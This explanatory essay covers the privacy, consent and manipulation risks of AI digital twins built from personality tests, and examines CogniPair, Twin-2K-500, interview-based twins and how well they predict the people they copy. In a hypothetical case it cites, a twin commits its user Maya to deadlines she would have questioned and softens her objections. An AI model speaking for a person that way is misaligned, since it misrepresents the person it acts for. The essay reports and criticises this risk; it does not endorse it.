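# Privacy, Consent and Manipulation Risks of AI Digital Twins Built from Personality Assessments

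## What a cognitive digital twin is, and who is involved

A cognitive digital twin (or "twin") is an AI model of one real person, meant to reproduce how that person talks, reacts and decides. Some companies and research teams build twins from a personality assessment, which is a questionnaire, interview or game whose answers they score as personality traits. After a user takes the assessment, the company or team sets up a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as that user. The twin then holds conversations the user never had, perhaps with another user's twin or a model of a hiring manager. A dating service may use the result to propose one match and drop another, or an employer may use it to decide which candidates to invite. *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dating service in which these steps produce a compatibility score for two people who have not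 yet met.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a study of the ethics and governance of such systems, gives a stricter definition. A twin claims to represent a particular person's mind, including their beliefs, preferences, emotion, judgement and style of communication, whereas a statistical model might describe only a population average. It typically changes as new data about the person comes in, and its output has consequences because someone uses it to predict, to intervene or to act in the person's name. By this standard, a twin made from one questionnaire and never updated is only a snapshot. Bonagiri and colleagues still apply the same concerns to a snapshot when someone uses it as though it revealed a specific person's mind. That seems right, since losing a job because of an outdated simulation is just as bad for an applicant as losing it because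 of a current one. The definition does not require a twin to be conscious or to share the identity of its original; a twin matters because people treat its output as evidence of what someone thinks, wants or would accept.

### The Big Five

Most assessments of this kind use the Big Five, the standard model of personality traits. The five traits are openness (to new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each trait.

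*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for building twins of 2,058 people in the United States, used a 44-item version of the test, in which participants answered each item on a five-point scale. A typical item might read "I am talkative", and a person who mildly agrees would answer 4. Some items are reverse-scored, so a 2 on "I tend to be quiet" counts as a 4 for extraversion. The extraversion score is the average of eight answers. Suppose that, after any reversals, a person's answers are 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 2, 3 and 3. They add up to 28, so the score is 3.5. Participants in the dataset averaged 2.87 with a standard deviation of 0.93, so this person is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, that is more outgoing than roughly three people in four.

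The score is an inferred trait, a characteristic that the company derives from a person's data and that the person did not state. The person never wrote "I am more outgoing than most". The score also leaves out a lot of detail. Someone who is talkative among friends but freezes in front of strangers can get the same 3.5 as someone who is mildly sociable everywhere, and a model that receives only the score cannot distinguish them.

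### How a language model comes to act as a person

A language model writes text that plausibly follows the text it is given. To make a twin, the provider prepares an instruction to answer as a certain person would and a set of facts about that person. Each time a message arrives, the software combines these with the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and the model writes the reply. The model itself doesn't change, so it can play a different user as soon as it is given different facts. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a prototype virtual town where twins socialise and work, describes this as the dominant method because it needs no extra training and works immediately for each new user. The method's known weakness is drift, in which the model contradicts earlier statements, changes its tone and gradually drops the role over a long conversation.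 Lin and colleagues therefore add a stored memory with three layers (working, episodic and semantic), which the software uses to include past exchanges and lasting facts about the user in the text.

A twin can be built from a few facts about a person or from a great many. One sample prompt from Ye and colleagues describes the personality in a few lines, with a type label and five trait scores, such as 0.90 for agreeableness on a scale from 0 to 1. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The model uses its general training to fill in whatever the facts leave out. A twin asked about its favourite holiday will name one even if the person it models never mentioned a holiday. A convincing reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured a particular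 person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses a narrower test of whether the model's questionnaire answers reflect the target individual or only general expectations about how people usually score.

A simulated conversation is dialogue that a twin generates but the real person never spoke. It can read exactly like a transcript of a real one.

### What sets a twin apart from its neighbours

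*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) defines a twin by its task, which is to answer new questions as a particular person would. This differs from the customer profiles that companies have kept for decades. A shop's profile might record that a customer has bought running shoes twice and opens marketing emails on Sundays, but not how she would react to a price rise or whether a blunt apology would placate her better than a voucher. A twin gives an answer to both questions, and to any other the shop asks. The paper also distinguishes twins from the coarser "personas" of market research, which give a model a few facts, such as age and region, and use its answers to represent a whole segment. Researchers can combine twins into any segment, but they can't recover individuals from a segment persona.

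An MIT Media Lab dating experiment presents the same participant both as a dashboard of personality and lifestyle data and as an avatar that talks. The dashboard shows a limited set of data, but users can keep asking the avatar new questions, which changes the privacy problem. A company can in principle list what it holds in a customer's profile, but it can't list everything the customer's twin could be made to predict, though each prediction is a guess.

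Assistants and chatbots are closer to the boundary between twins and other software. Software that books a flight on request is not a twin. Bonagiri and colleagues count an assistant as a twin when it acts on a model of how the user thinks or communicates. In their view, a companion chatbot moves closer to being a twin as it builds up a long-term picture of the user's mind and its output starts to shape decisions. They classify systems by what they do, regardless of the vendor's label.

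The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where John Vickers of NASA coined it in 2010. An industrial twin is a computer model of a physical object, such as a jet engine, and in the strict sense of the term it is updated with live data. Sensors report temperature and vibration, and engineers use the updated model to predict when a part will fail. A twin built from a personality assessment usually has no live feed, so if the user changes jobs, falls ill or changes her mind, the model stays the same until someone gives it new data. Some systems update the user's profile as conversations accumulate, as Lin and colleagues do. But a remark in a chat is much weaker evidence of a preference than a thermometer reading is of an engine's temperature, so the word "twin" suggests more precision than models of people have so far shown.

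A voice clone learns from recordings how a person sounds and then speaks any words that someone types in, and a face clone does the same for appearance. Another person chooses the content in both cases, whereas a twin's model produces it, possibly as plain text with no voice or face. The techniques are easy to combine, and the MIT avatar, for example, speaks aloud. A clone typically causes harm when people believe that the real person said the words. A twin can cause harm even when everybody involved knows that the conversation was simulated, because an employer or an insurer may still act on the prediction.

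### What people use twins for

In matchmaking, two users' twins hold a first conversation, and the service decides whether to recommend the pair based on how it goes. In hiring and team planning, an employer's system interviews a candidate's twin or tries out combinations of colleagues' twins. *Do You Need A Digital Twin To Get Hired?* (Michaelides, 2026) reports that AI versions of candidates are already entering recruitment. In market research, companies survey twins because real surveys are slow and expensive. Vendors such as Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026, sell on-demand panels of simulated respondents. As a personal assistant, a twin drafts messages, negotiates or attends meetings in the user's name.

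Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of use here. An assistant acts as someone, while in market research and most hiring uses, an organisation simulates someone and then decides for itself what to do. Many systems will do both. The user will probably hear about a bad email that her assistant sent, but she may never see any trace of a bad simulation.

### Four parties and their interests

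The user is the person the twin models. The provider is the company that builds and runs the twin. A client is an organisation that pays to query twins or receive their results, such as an employer or a retailer. The counterpart is the other person in a real or simulated conversation, or that person's twin.

Their interests overlap enough for the arrangement to work, but they also conflict. A job applicant wants the post but would rather not reveal the lowest salary she would accept or that she hopes to move abroad in two years. The employer, as client, would pay to learn both. The provider earns money from the applicant, the employer or both. Once it has built the twin, each further query costs it little, so it has a continuing incentive to find more clients and more uses. The counterpart may be a future colleague whose own twin took part in a simulated team meeting with hers. He wants an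 accurate picture of the applicant, so a twin that flatters her works against him. He also has as much reason as she does to care where the transcript goes.

Their interests can also differ over price. In the town Lin and colleagues imagine, companies employ people's twins at a much lower price, and one user's twin works as a high school counsellor. The client saves money, but what the user gains depends on terms the provider writes.

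In one of two hypothetical cases from Bonagiri and colleagues, Maya, a designer who leads a team, buys a product that builds a twin from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions. The twin answers for her in routine matters. Her managers and customers like the quicker responses, but the twin also commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Maya bears most of the harm, even though she is both the user and the paying customer.

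Diego, a patient at a mental-health clinic, is in a weaker position. His care team tests possible treatments on a model of him before trying them on him. He never interacts with the system, so he is its "user" only in the sense that the twin models him. The clinic, which is the client, at least wants him to get well. Bonagiri and colleagues ask what happens if an insurer later uses the same model to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. As the new client, the insurer could have interests directly opposed to his.

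One organisation can also hold several roles. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from an existing German household survey to show that companies could do the same with customer records they already hold. A retailer that did so would be both provider and client, and the people it modelled might never have taken an assessment or heard of digital twins.

### Three legal terms

EU and UK data-protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even an answer of 4 to "I am talkative", stored under an account number with no name, is personal data as long as someone can connect the number to the user.

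The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. A provider that designs an assessment and decides to turn the answers into twins is a controller. An employer that has applicants' twins interviewed for its own vacancies is usually a controller too, even if it calls itself only a customer of the provider, because it chose the purpose.

Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person, such as preferences or behaviour. Using software to turn eight answers into an extraversion score is profiling, and so is asking a twin whether the user would accept a transfer to another city. The query to the twin counts as profiling even if nobody bases a decision on the answer.

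Three questions matter most for the person behind the twin. The first is what data the provider collects and what it infers from them. The second is who can use the output besides the service she signed up for. The third is how the output can influence her, whether through open advice she is free to ignore or through manipulation, which is hidden or exploits a weakness in her judgement.

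## What data is collected and how it becomes a twin

CogniPair, the dating and hiring system from Ye and colleagues, is a good example because they published its formulas, language model prompts and sample output. In the dating version, a user completes a personality assessment and a questionnaire about what she wants in a partner, and the software builds her twin from the answers.

In the main experiment, though, Ye and colleagues built 551 twins without using a personality assessment. They used records from a speed-dating study at Columbia University, whose results first appeared in 2006. Participants had rated themselves from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and had divided 100 points among six qualities to show how much each mattered in a partner. Ye and colleagues inferred Big Five scores from these numbers some two decades after the participants provided them.

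### How five trait scores shape a reply

CogniPair places five software modules between the trait scores and the language model. The layout comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which specialised brain processes compete for a shared workspace, and the winning content becomes available to all of them. Ye and colleagues call their agents conscious. Whether they are right makes little difference to privacy, because each module produces new numbers about a real person either way.

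| Module | What it does in a conversation | Trait that tunes it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Detects feeling in a message and sets how strongly the twin reacts | Neuroticism |
| Memory | Retrieves earlier remarks and general knowledge | Openness |
| Planning | Breaks an aim, such as building rapport, into steps | Conscientiousness |
| Social norms | Checks for politeness, oversharing and a fair balance of talk | Agreeableness |
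| Goal tracking | Checks whether the conversation is getting anywhere | Extraversion |

A higher neuroticism score gives emotional processing more weight, and a higher conscientiousness score makes planning more thorough. Tying each module to one trait keeps the system simple, but a person may show a trait in some situations and not in others. Someone may plan her work to the hour but never plan a conversation, and her twin will still use a strong planning module on dates.

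When a message arrives, each module processes it separately. The software scores how relevant each output is, passes the most relevant one to the other modules, and repeats the round until the outputs stop changing much. It then combines them:

Reply = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + α₃R₃ + α₄R₄ + α₅R₅ + βG

Each R is one module's output, and each α is that output's weight, which depends on the user's personality scores. G is the main content of the workspace where the modules share information, and β is its weight. The reply is a weighted blend of the five outputs and G.

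The software converts the modules' text outputs into lists of numbers so it can add them, then turns the result into a written instruction for GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model that composes the reply. In one worked example, a person writes that she is nervous about a job interview the next day. The emotion module gets a weight of 0.31, planning 0.28, memory 0.21, social norms 0.12 and goal tracking 0.08. The emotion output favours reassurance while the planning output favours practical steps, so the software registers a conflict and evens out the weights slightly, to 0.29, 0.25, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10. GPT-4o then reassures her and lists some steps. The formula is less exact than it looks, because a weight of 0.29 becomes a note in the instruction and does not force GPT-4o to devote 29% of the reply to emotion.

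The personality scores themselves also change. After each interaction the software applies a second rule:

New P = old P + η∇J

P is the set of personality values and J is a score for how successful the interaction was. The gradient, ∇J, shows how much J would rise or fall if each personality value changed slightly, and the learning rate, η, scales the change made to P. If a twin has an extraversion value of 0.45, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient for extraversion is 0.2, the new value is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. After ten conversations with the same gradient, the value would reach 0.65 and the twin would count as rather outgoing.

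Ye and colleagues present this as personality growth. People do change through experience, but the user never had this conversation and may be as reserved as she was before. The paper describes J only as a measure of interaction success, so whoever defines success decides how the twin's personality changes. A dating service that counted long, lively conversations as successful would, over time, tend to make the twins livelier than their users.

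### Emma and Michael

Ye and colleagues illustrate the dating version with two invented users. Emma is a 28-year-old marketing director who likes travel and the outdoors, and Michael is a 31-year-old software engineer who likes music, cooking and technology. On a scale from 0 to 1, Emma scores 0.70 for extraversion and 0.62 for conscientiousness, while Michael scores 0.45 and 0.82. They are closer on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each profile also includes ratings out of ten for dating qualities such as attractiveness (8.2 for Emma, 7.8 for Michael).

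Emma's twin opens with her job, her hiking and her habit of visiting a new country each year. Michael's twin brings up the guitar, concerts and cooking, and asks which country she liked best. Emma's twin picks Japan, and Michael's twin replies that it is at the top of his list and that he recently started making ramen from scratch after watching a documentary about Japanese food.

The software records a reading between 0 and 1 for every module beside each remark. Emma's memory reading rises from 0.35 during her introduction to 0.72 when Japan comes up, and Michael's emotion reading rises from 0.45 to 0.79. A high memory reading shows that the memory module contributed a lot to the reply, and it would be just as high if a real Emma had never been to Japan. Ye and colleagues go too far when they interpret Emma's reading as a sign of authentic experience and Michael's as genuine excitement.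 The printed profiles don't mention Japan, ramen or a documentary, so these details most likely came from the language model.

After the conversation, each twin rates it for attraction, similarity, comfort and interest, and answers yes or no. The software records a match only if both answers are yes, as they are here. Emma and Michael then receive a report that puts their compatibility at 87%, with sub-scores of 83% for emotional connection, 91% for conversation flow, 78% for shared interests, 85% for value alignment and 84% for long-term potential.

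Ye and colleagues give no formula for the 87%. The five sub-scores average 84.2%, so it is not their simple mean. For a weighted average to reach 87%, conversation flow would need at least a third of the total weight, and more than half if the other four counted equally. Conversation flow is probably also what a language model produces best, whoever it is imitating. A user who sees only "87%" can't know any of this. The score for "long-term potential" is also a guess, because it is based on a few minutes of simulated small talk.

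The report also lists conversation starters, including a question about the documentary that inspired Michael's cooking. If Michael were a real user who had never seen such a film, his date would start by asking him about something only his twin had mentioned. He might be amused or wonder what else his twin had told her.

The system stores much more data than it displays. Ye and colleagues report that it keeps complete conversation histories, traces of each twin's "internal mental states", a record of how each relationship developed, and a map of the social network that forms among the twins. At five readings per turn, an eight-turn date adds at least 40 numbers to the record, and a twin can go on any number of dates.

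### A game in place of a questionnaire

People often answer personality questions in a way that makes them look good, which psychologists call self-presentation. In the survey behind Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues included a 13-item test of how flatteringly participants describe themselves. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on agreeableness (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and conscientiousness (0.37), and low on neuroticism (−0.41). Some of the flattering answers may be accurate, since considerate people can truthfully describe themselves as considerate. Still, a provider has good reason to suspect that its questionnaire makes users look a little nicer and calmer than they are.

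Ye and colleagues assess personality through an adventure game of 12 to 15 scenes. In the first scene, the player chooses between the mountains, a forest, a busy town and a quiet beach. The sample player chooses the mountains. A language model interprets this as comfort with a challenge and perhaps a preference for solitude over the town, and scores her 65 out of 100 for openness and 45 for extraversion. When asked what she is looking forward to, she mentions the view, a sense of accomplishment and some quiet time to think. The model's second estimate of her extraversion is 35.

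The software attaches a confidence value to each estimate, 0.2 for the first (45) and 0.3 for the second (35). The combined score fits an average weighted by those values: (0.2 × 45 + 0.3 × 35) ÷ 0.5 = 39. Later the player arrives at a party where she knows only the host and waits in a quiet corner. Her extraversion score falls from 36 to 30 and her neuroticism rises from 37 to 42. By the end she scores 83 for conscientiousness and 32 for extraversion, and she has a list of tendencies that includes discomfort with sudden change and loyalty in relationships.

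The published example also contains a score that doesn't match the formula. After the second scene, in which the player suggests a compromise to two arguing hikers, the same weighted average would give her about 67 for agreeableness. The printed profile has 78, which is higher than either of the two estimates that went into it (50 and 75). The software may apply a further adjustment, or the example may contain a mistake. A player would have no way to find out, because she sees only the story and not the analysis.

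In a test with 45 people, the game's scores correlated at 0.82 with those of a standard Big Five questionnaire, and Ye and colleagues report clearly less self-presentation. This is promising, but the sample is small. Because the game and the questionnaire mostly agree, the game's advantage lies in the cases where they differ, largely those where users gave a different impression in each.

The user loses control over what she reveals when she plays the game. A questionnaire item such as "I am talkative" shows her what the provider is about to learn, and she can answer frankly, shade the answer or skip it. In the game, she can't tell that the mountains lower her extraversion score. The software also picks scenes that target the traits with the least certain estimates, so a player who reveals little about one trait can expect more scenes about it. A provider can fairly reply that a flattering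 twin misleads the counterpart, but shading an answer is not always deceitful. An applicant who gets nervous before presentations, and has learned to prepare for them, may have a good reason not to mention the nervousness, and one of the game's scenes is about this nervousness.

### Interviews, surveys and records that already exist

Other teams collect far more data than CogniPair does. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants told their life stories from childhood on, and one question invited them to talk about their own arrests or those of friends, relatives and loved ones. In Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality*, a reporter who answered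 questions for nearly two hours describes topics including vaccines, policing and coping with emotions.

A model can use a long interview to infer facts that the participant never stated. Park and colleagues compared their interview transcripts with the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, after removing survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The transcripts still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In one example, a participant who never discussed his employment mentions that he is enrolled in school, and the model infers that he probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. He might not expect a remark about his studies to be used to answer a question about his employment.

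The Twin-2K-500 survey is more structured. Toubia and colleagues asked 500 questions in three waves and repeated 88 of them in a fourth. Participants spent almost two and a half hours in all and received $37. More than half of the questions, 279, came from personality tests. Another 85 tested cognitive abilities such as logic, numeracy and financial literacy. Thirty-four covered economic preferences, including how much participants trusted a stranger with money and how they weighed losses against gains, and 48 tested for common errors of judgement. For another 40, participants saw a product at a randomly chosen price and said whether they would buy it. The remaining 14 covered basic facts such as age, income, religion and political party.

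Companies may find the pricing answers and errors of judgement more useful for selling than the Big Five scores. The personality tests also include 22 questions on depression and 21 on anxiety, which few people would expect in a market-research twin.

To create a twin, the software writes out each question, the options and the person's answer as text. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives an extract from one such record, beginning with a question about where in the United States the person lives, followed by five regions and the answer, "Midwest". Raw answers preserve more detail than CogniPair's trait scores, but the full record goes to the language model with every query, so even a retailer's query about shampoo includes the person's answers about depression.

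A twin can also be built from existing records, in which case the user may not fill out a form. The German household survey that Kinzinger and Hartmann used contains more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. The MIT Media Lab project builds its dating avatar from a participant's digital footprint. A provider could similarly combine a short quiz with public social media posts, and the user would probably think the quiz was the whole assessment.

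Workplace email and meeting transcripts, such as those used to build the twin of the hypothetical designer Maya, show how a person actually writes to colleagues and what she agrees to under pressure. They also record what her colleagues wrote and said. Interviews pose the same privacy problem on a smaller scale. If a participant mentions a brother's arrest, that fact becomes part of the participant's twin, even though the brother took no assessment.

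### Four layers of data

These inputs and outputs fall into four layers. The last column describes what a user could expect to see in a service designed like CogniPair.

| Layer | Example | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied: what the user states | Emma's entry that she likes travel and the outdoors | Yes, she entered it herself |
| Observed: what the user does or has written elsewhere | The player's choice of a quiet corner at a party; old emails | She knows what she did, but often not that the provider records or scores it |
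| Inferred: what the provider derives about her | An extraversion score of 32; "uncomfortable with sudden changes" | Perhaps a summary, seldom the reasoning |
| Generated: what the simulation produces | The twin's remark about Japan; an emotion reading of 0.79; the 87% score | The match report, but not the full transcript or the module readings |

The layers further down the table are less visible and contain more data. A user fills in a form once, but her twin can generate new transcripts every night. The layers also affect one another. Under CogniPair's update rule, a generated conversation changes the personality values, which then shape the next conversation. After a few rounds, a provider that keeps no history of the values couldn't tell how much of a score came from the user and how much from her twin's simulated dates.

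### What data minimisation would remove

Under the data minimisation principle in EU and UK law, a controller may process only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, so what it may collect depends on that purpose. There is no obvious need for a dating service to collect 40 answers about product prices, or for a market researcher studying shampoo to ask about arrests in someone's family. Necessity is harder to judge when the provider argues that more data makes a better twin.

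Park and colleagues found that twins built from full interviews gave the same answer as the real person on 69.4% of General Social Survey items, compared with 60.4% for twins built only from demographic facts such as age and gender. When they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, equivalent to cutting a two-hour interview to 24 minutes, the figure was still 67.1%. A fifth of the material therefore kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics alone. Because random deletion leaves a little of every topic, this is stronger evidence that interviews can be shorter than that they can omit sensitive questions.

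For other purposes, the additional data barely improved accuracy, if at all. In economic games played for real money, Park and colleagues' twins had an average error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 with demographic facts alone, and 0.29 with the interview and surveys added. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a similar result from Peng and colleagues, who tested Twin-2K-500 twins on 164 new outcomes. Accuracy was 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with just the 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with the full record, which includes hundreds of answers about personality, anxiety and money.

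Kinzinger and Hartmann's experiment suggests a way to cut survey questions. They ranked the questions by how widely people's answers varied, since a question that nearly everyone answers alike reveals little about any one person, and then added them in steps. Accuracy kept rising, but the last quarter of the ranking added little.

A serious argument against collecting too little data is that a model with little information about a person falls back on what is typical. Park and colleagues' demographic twins matched a generic twin 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic twin 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. A user might reasonably prefer to reveal more to get a less stereotyped twin, but that should be her choice, and it only makes sense where the additional data has been shown to help. A provider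 that wants all 500 answers should be able to show that its twin does worse at the stated task without them.

Minimisation also applies to what the provider keeps and passes on. When Toubia and colleagues gave the model a summary instead of the full record, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. With a summary, the provider need not send the depression answers with every query, although it still has to collect them to write the summary. CogniPair's game lets the player choose a locally run model instead of GPT-4o, which limits who receives her free-text answers but not what the provider learns from them. Once both twins have returned a yes, a dating service could delete the module readings and most of the transcript without removing anything Emma and Michael would have seen.

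A deleted answer can sometimes be estimated from the answers that remain. In the Twin-2K-500 data, neuroticism and depression scores correlate at 0.62. The average depression score is 11.3, with a standard deviation of 10.25, so the best simple estimate for someone one standard deviation above the mean on neuroticism is 11.3 + 0.62 × 10.25, or about 17.7. A provider that deletes the answers to all 22 depression questions but keeps the Big Five can still make this estimate, although it will be badly wrong for many people.

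## How closely twins match the people they copy

Researchers test a twin by asking it questions that the real person has also answered, keeping those answers out of the twin's data, and comparing the two sets of responses. They measure the match in three main ways, and a twin can do well on one measure and badly on another, so "85% accurate" means little unless the provider says which measure it used.

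### Accuracy, normalised accuracy and correlation

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the twin and the person give the same answer. When the answers are on a scale, many researchers give partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Researchers call both measures accuracy.

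Someone who answers 5 to a question today may answer 4 in two weeks, so it would be unfair to expect her twin to match her earlier answers more closely than she does. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own accuracy when she answers the same questions again. For the Twin-2K-500 dataset, Toubia and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the participants' own accuracy, about 0.82, which includes partial credit for near misses.

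The twins' normalised score of 88% makes them look like closer copies than they are, because random answers to the same questions scored 72% (0.59 before normalisation). The twins got a little over halfway from that baseline to 100%.

Correlation across people measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel a lack of control, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins built only from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. An employer choosing between two applicants mainly needs to know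 how they differ, whereas a user whose twin speaks for her needs the answer itself to be right.

A twin can also be accurate just by giving typical answers. Suppose 80% of employees would refuse a transfer to another city. A twin that always refuses is right for those employees and wrong for the 20% who would accept. In the survey that Park and colleagues used, always picking the most common answer was 59.3% accurate, about one percentage point below the accuracy of their twins built from demographics.

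### How twins do on surveys

In the original 2024 version of their interview study, Park and colleagues reported a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research programme on AI copies of personalities, gives a figure of about 70% on the same measure for twins built from demographics alone, so the interviews added roughly 15 points. It also stresses that the test covers recorded answers and not conversation.

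In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and gave some twins both the interview and survey answers. Those twins matched the real person's answers on 72.8% of questions. Participants matched their own answers on 79.5% two weeks later, so the twins' accuracy was about 92% of the participants' own consistency. Always picking the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. The study's highest accuracy was 75.2%, or about 95% on that scale. It came from Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model that the team had trained on other participants' interviews, survey answers and replies to the test questions.

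The Big Five scores of the Claude-based twins had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test. This correlation overstates the match, because twins built from demographics reached 0.73 even though their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average scores. The likely reason is one Peng and colleagues raise about the original study, which calculated correlations across each person's answers and not across people. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a twin can reproduce that pattern without information about the individual. The average error is more informative. On the five-point trait scale, it fell from 0.65 for demographic twins to 0.47 for the best twins, compared with 0.30 for participants' own retests, so the interviews and surveys did add information about each person.

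In a harder test, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The twins were barely more accurate than the model with no personal facts. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the real people, compared with 0.15 for twins built from demographics and 0.08 for the model with no personal facts.

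A correlation of 0.20 is of little use for judging one person. If an employer used such twins to sort applicants into a more willing half and a less willing half, and the answers followed a bell curve, the twins would put about 56% of applicants in the correct half, compared with 50% by chance. A retailer with a million customers might still profit from those six points, but they wouldn't help the roughly 44% of applicants placed in the wrong half.

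Some of the errors also lean in one direction. Compared with the people they modelled, Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that were more accepting of algorithmic hiring and that treated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A provider that asked its twins whether users would mind a new use of their data would probably get too favourable an answer.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, checked whether other language models do better with the same dataset. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins were better at reproducing the overall pattern of one person's answers than at ranking people on any one question. Their answers were also closer to the average, so people with extreme opinions tended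 to get twins with milder ones.

One task describes a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the real participants refused the vaccine. Among the twins, which Zhang and Ma tested on five models, the highest refusal rate was 9.4%. Going by the death rates, the vaccine is the safer choice, and the twins nearly always took it. A clinic that consulted such twins before recommending a risky treatment would expect far fewer refusals than it would get.

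Kinzinger and Hartmann's results look much better. They tested twins of 500 people on 183 held-back questions from the German household survey. One model had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and another had the best correlation, 0.59. The table compares three studies by how much the person's own data added.

| Study | Subject of the questions | Twin's accuracy | Accuracy without data about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
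| Park and colleagues, revised | Attitudes, family, work, religion | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Peng and colleagues | New studies on politics, technology, consumption and other topics | 74.8% | 73.4% (untailored model) |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, one model and set-up | Work, housing, migration, income and other topics | 76.2% | 65–66% (same model, untailored) |

The studies score answers differently, so the gaps are more informative than the scores themselves. The gap is 13.5 points for Park and colleagues, about 11 for Kinzinger and Hartmann, and only 1.4 for Peng and colleagues. The choice of questions probably explains much of this variation. About 22% of Kinzinger and Hartmann's test questions concerned migration and integration and 16% concerned housing, while only 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a person's circumstances tend to be related, so a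 model that knows when someone moved to Germany can often work out related answers. Peng and colleagues mostly asked how people would react to something new, which is much harder to predict from old answers.

The twins are best at inferring personal circumstances such as income and family background, which many people would rather keep private, and worse at predicting reactions, which is what most services sell them for.

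*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* directly tests whether a model can match a person more closely than typical answers do. Four language models read a person's Facebook posts and filled out a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The paper compares the results with answers based on how people in general score, and with each model's answers when it had no posts to read. The posts did not consistently help, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best for people near the middle of a trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

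In a separate test, the models received the person's actual trait scores and only had to answer in line with them. GPT-4's answers matched the scores most clearly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Newer models might do better, since all the models in the study are well behind current ones. A provider that builds twins from social media should still have to pass the same test. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a twin seems calm and friendly because the user is or because the model usually answers that way.

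### How well twins predict a date

In the main test of CogniPair, Ye and colleagues compared the decisions that the 551 speed-dating twins made after simulated dates with the decisions of the real participants in the Columbia study. They report that the system predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the best of the other AI designs they tried.

The 77.8% accuracy depends on preferences from every stage of the study. Accuracy fell to 58.9% with only the preferences that participants stated before their dates. If participants reported the later preferences after meeting people, a dating service would not have them when it proposes a first date, and 58.9% would be the fairer figure.

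It's also hard to tell how much the simulated conversations contribute, because Ye and colleagues compare their system with other AI designs but not with a simple rule. A match requires two people to say yes, so most speed dates may well end without one. If four in five did, a program that always predicted "no match" would be right 80% of the time.

Twenty participants watched recordings of their own twins on simulated dates. On average, they rated the twins' behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for faithfulness, and they agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. Ten other people watched their own twins in job interviews, gave an average rating of 5.8 and agreed with 81% of the choices.

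Small studies like these can show that users recognise themselves in their twins, and they can identify twins that nobody recognises, which would not be worth testing further. But a high rating is weak evidence that the twin would predict what the person does, because a pleasant, sensible character may feel familiar to many people. Ye and colleagues could have checked this by also showing each participant the twin of a stranger of similar age and background, without revealing which was which. If the stranger's twin had also scored 5.6, the rating would have reflected general plausibility.

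Agreement on choices can be high by chance too. If a participant and her twin each independently say yes to 80% of dates, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). With only 20 people, 74% is hard to distinguish from 68%.

Older research also casts doubt on compatibility scores. For *Is romantic desire predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) ran two speed-dating studies in which single people first completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences. They split attraction into how much a person tends to desire others, how much others tend to desire that person, and how much one person desires a specific partner beyond those two tendencies. Machine learning could partly predict the two general tendencies from the questionnaires, but no combination of answers predicted desire for a specific partner.

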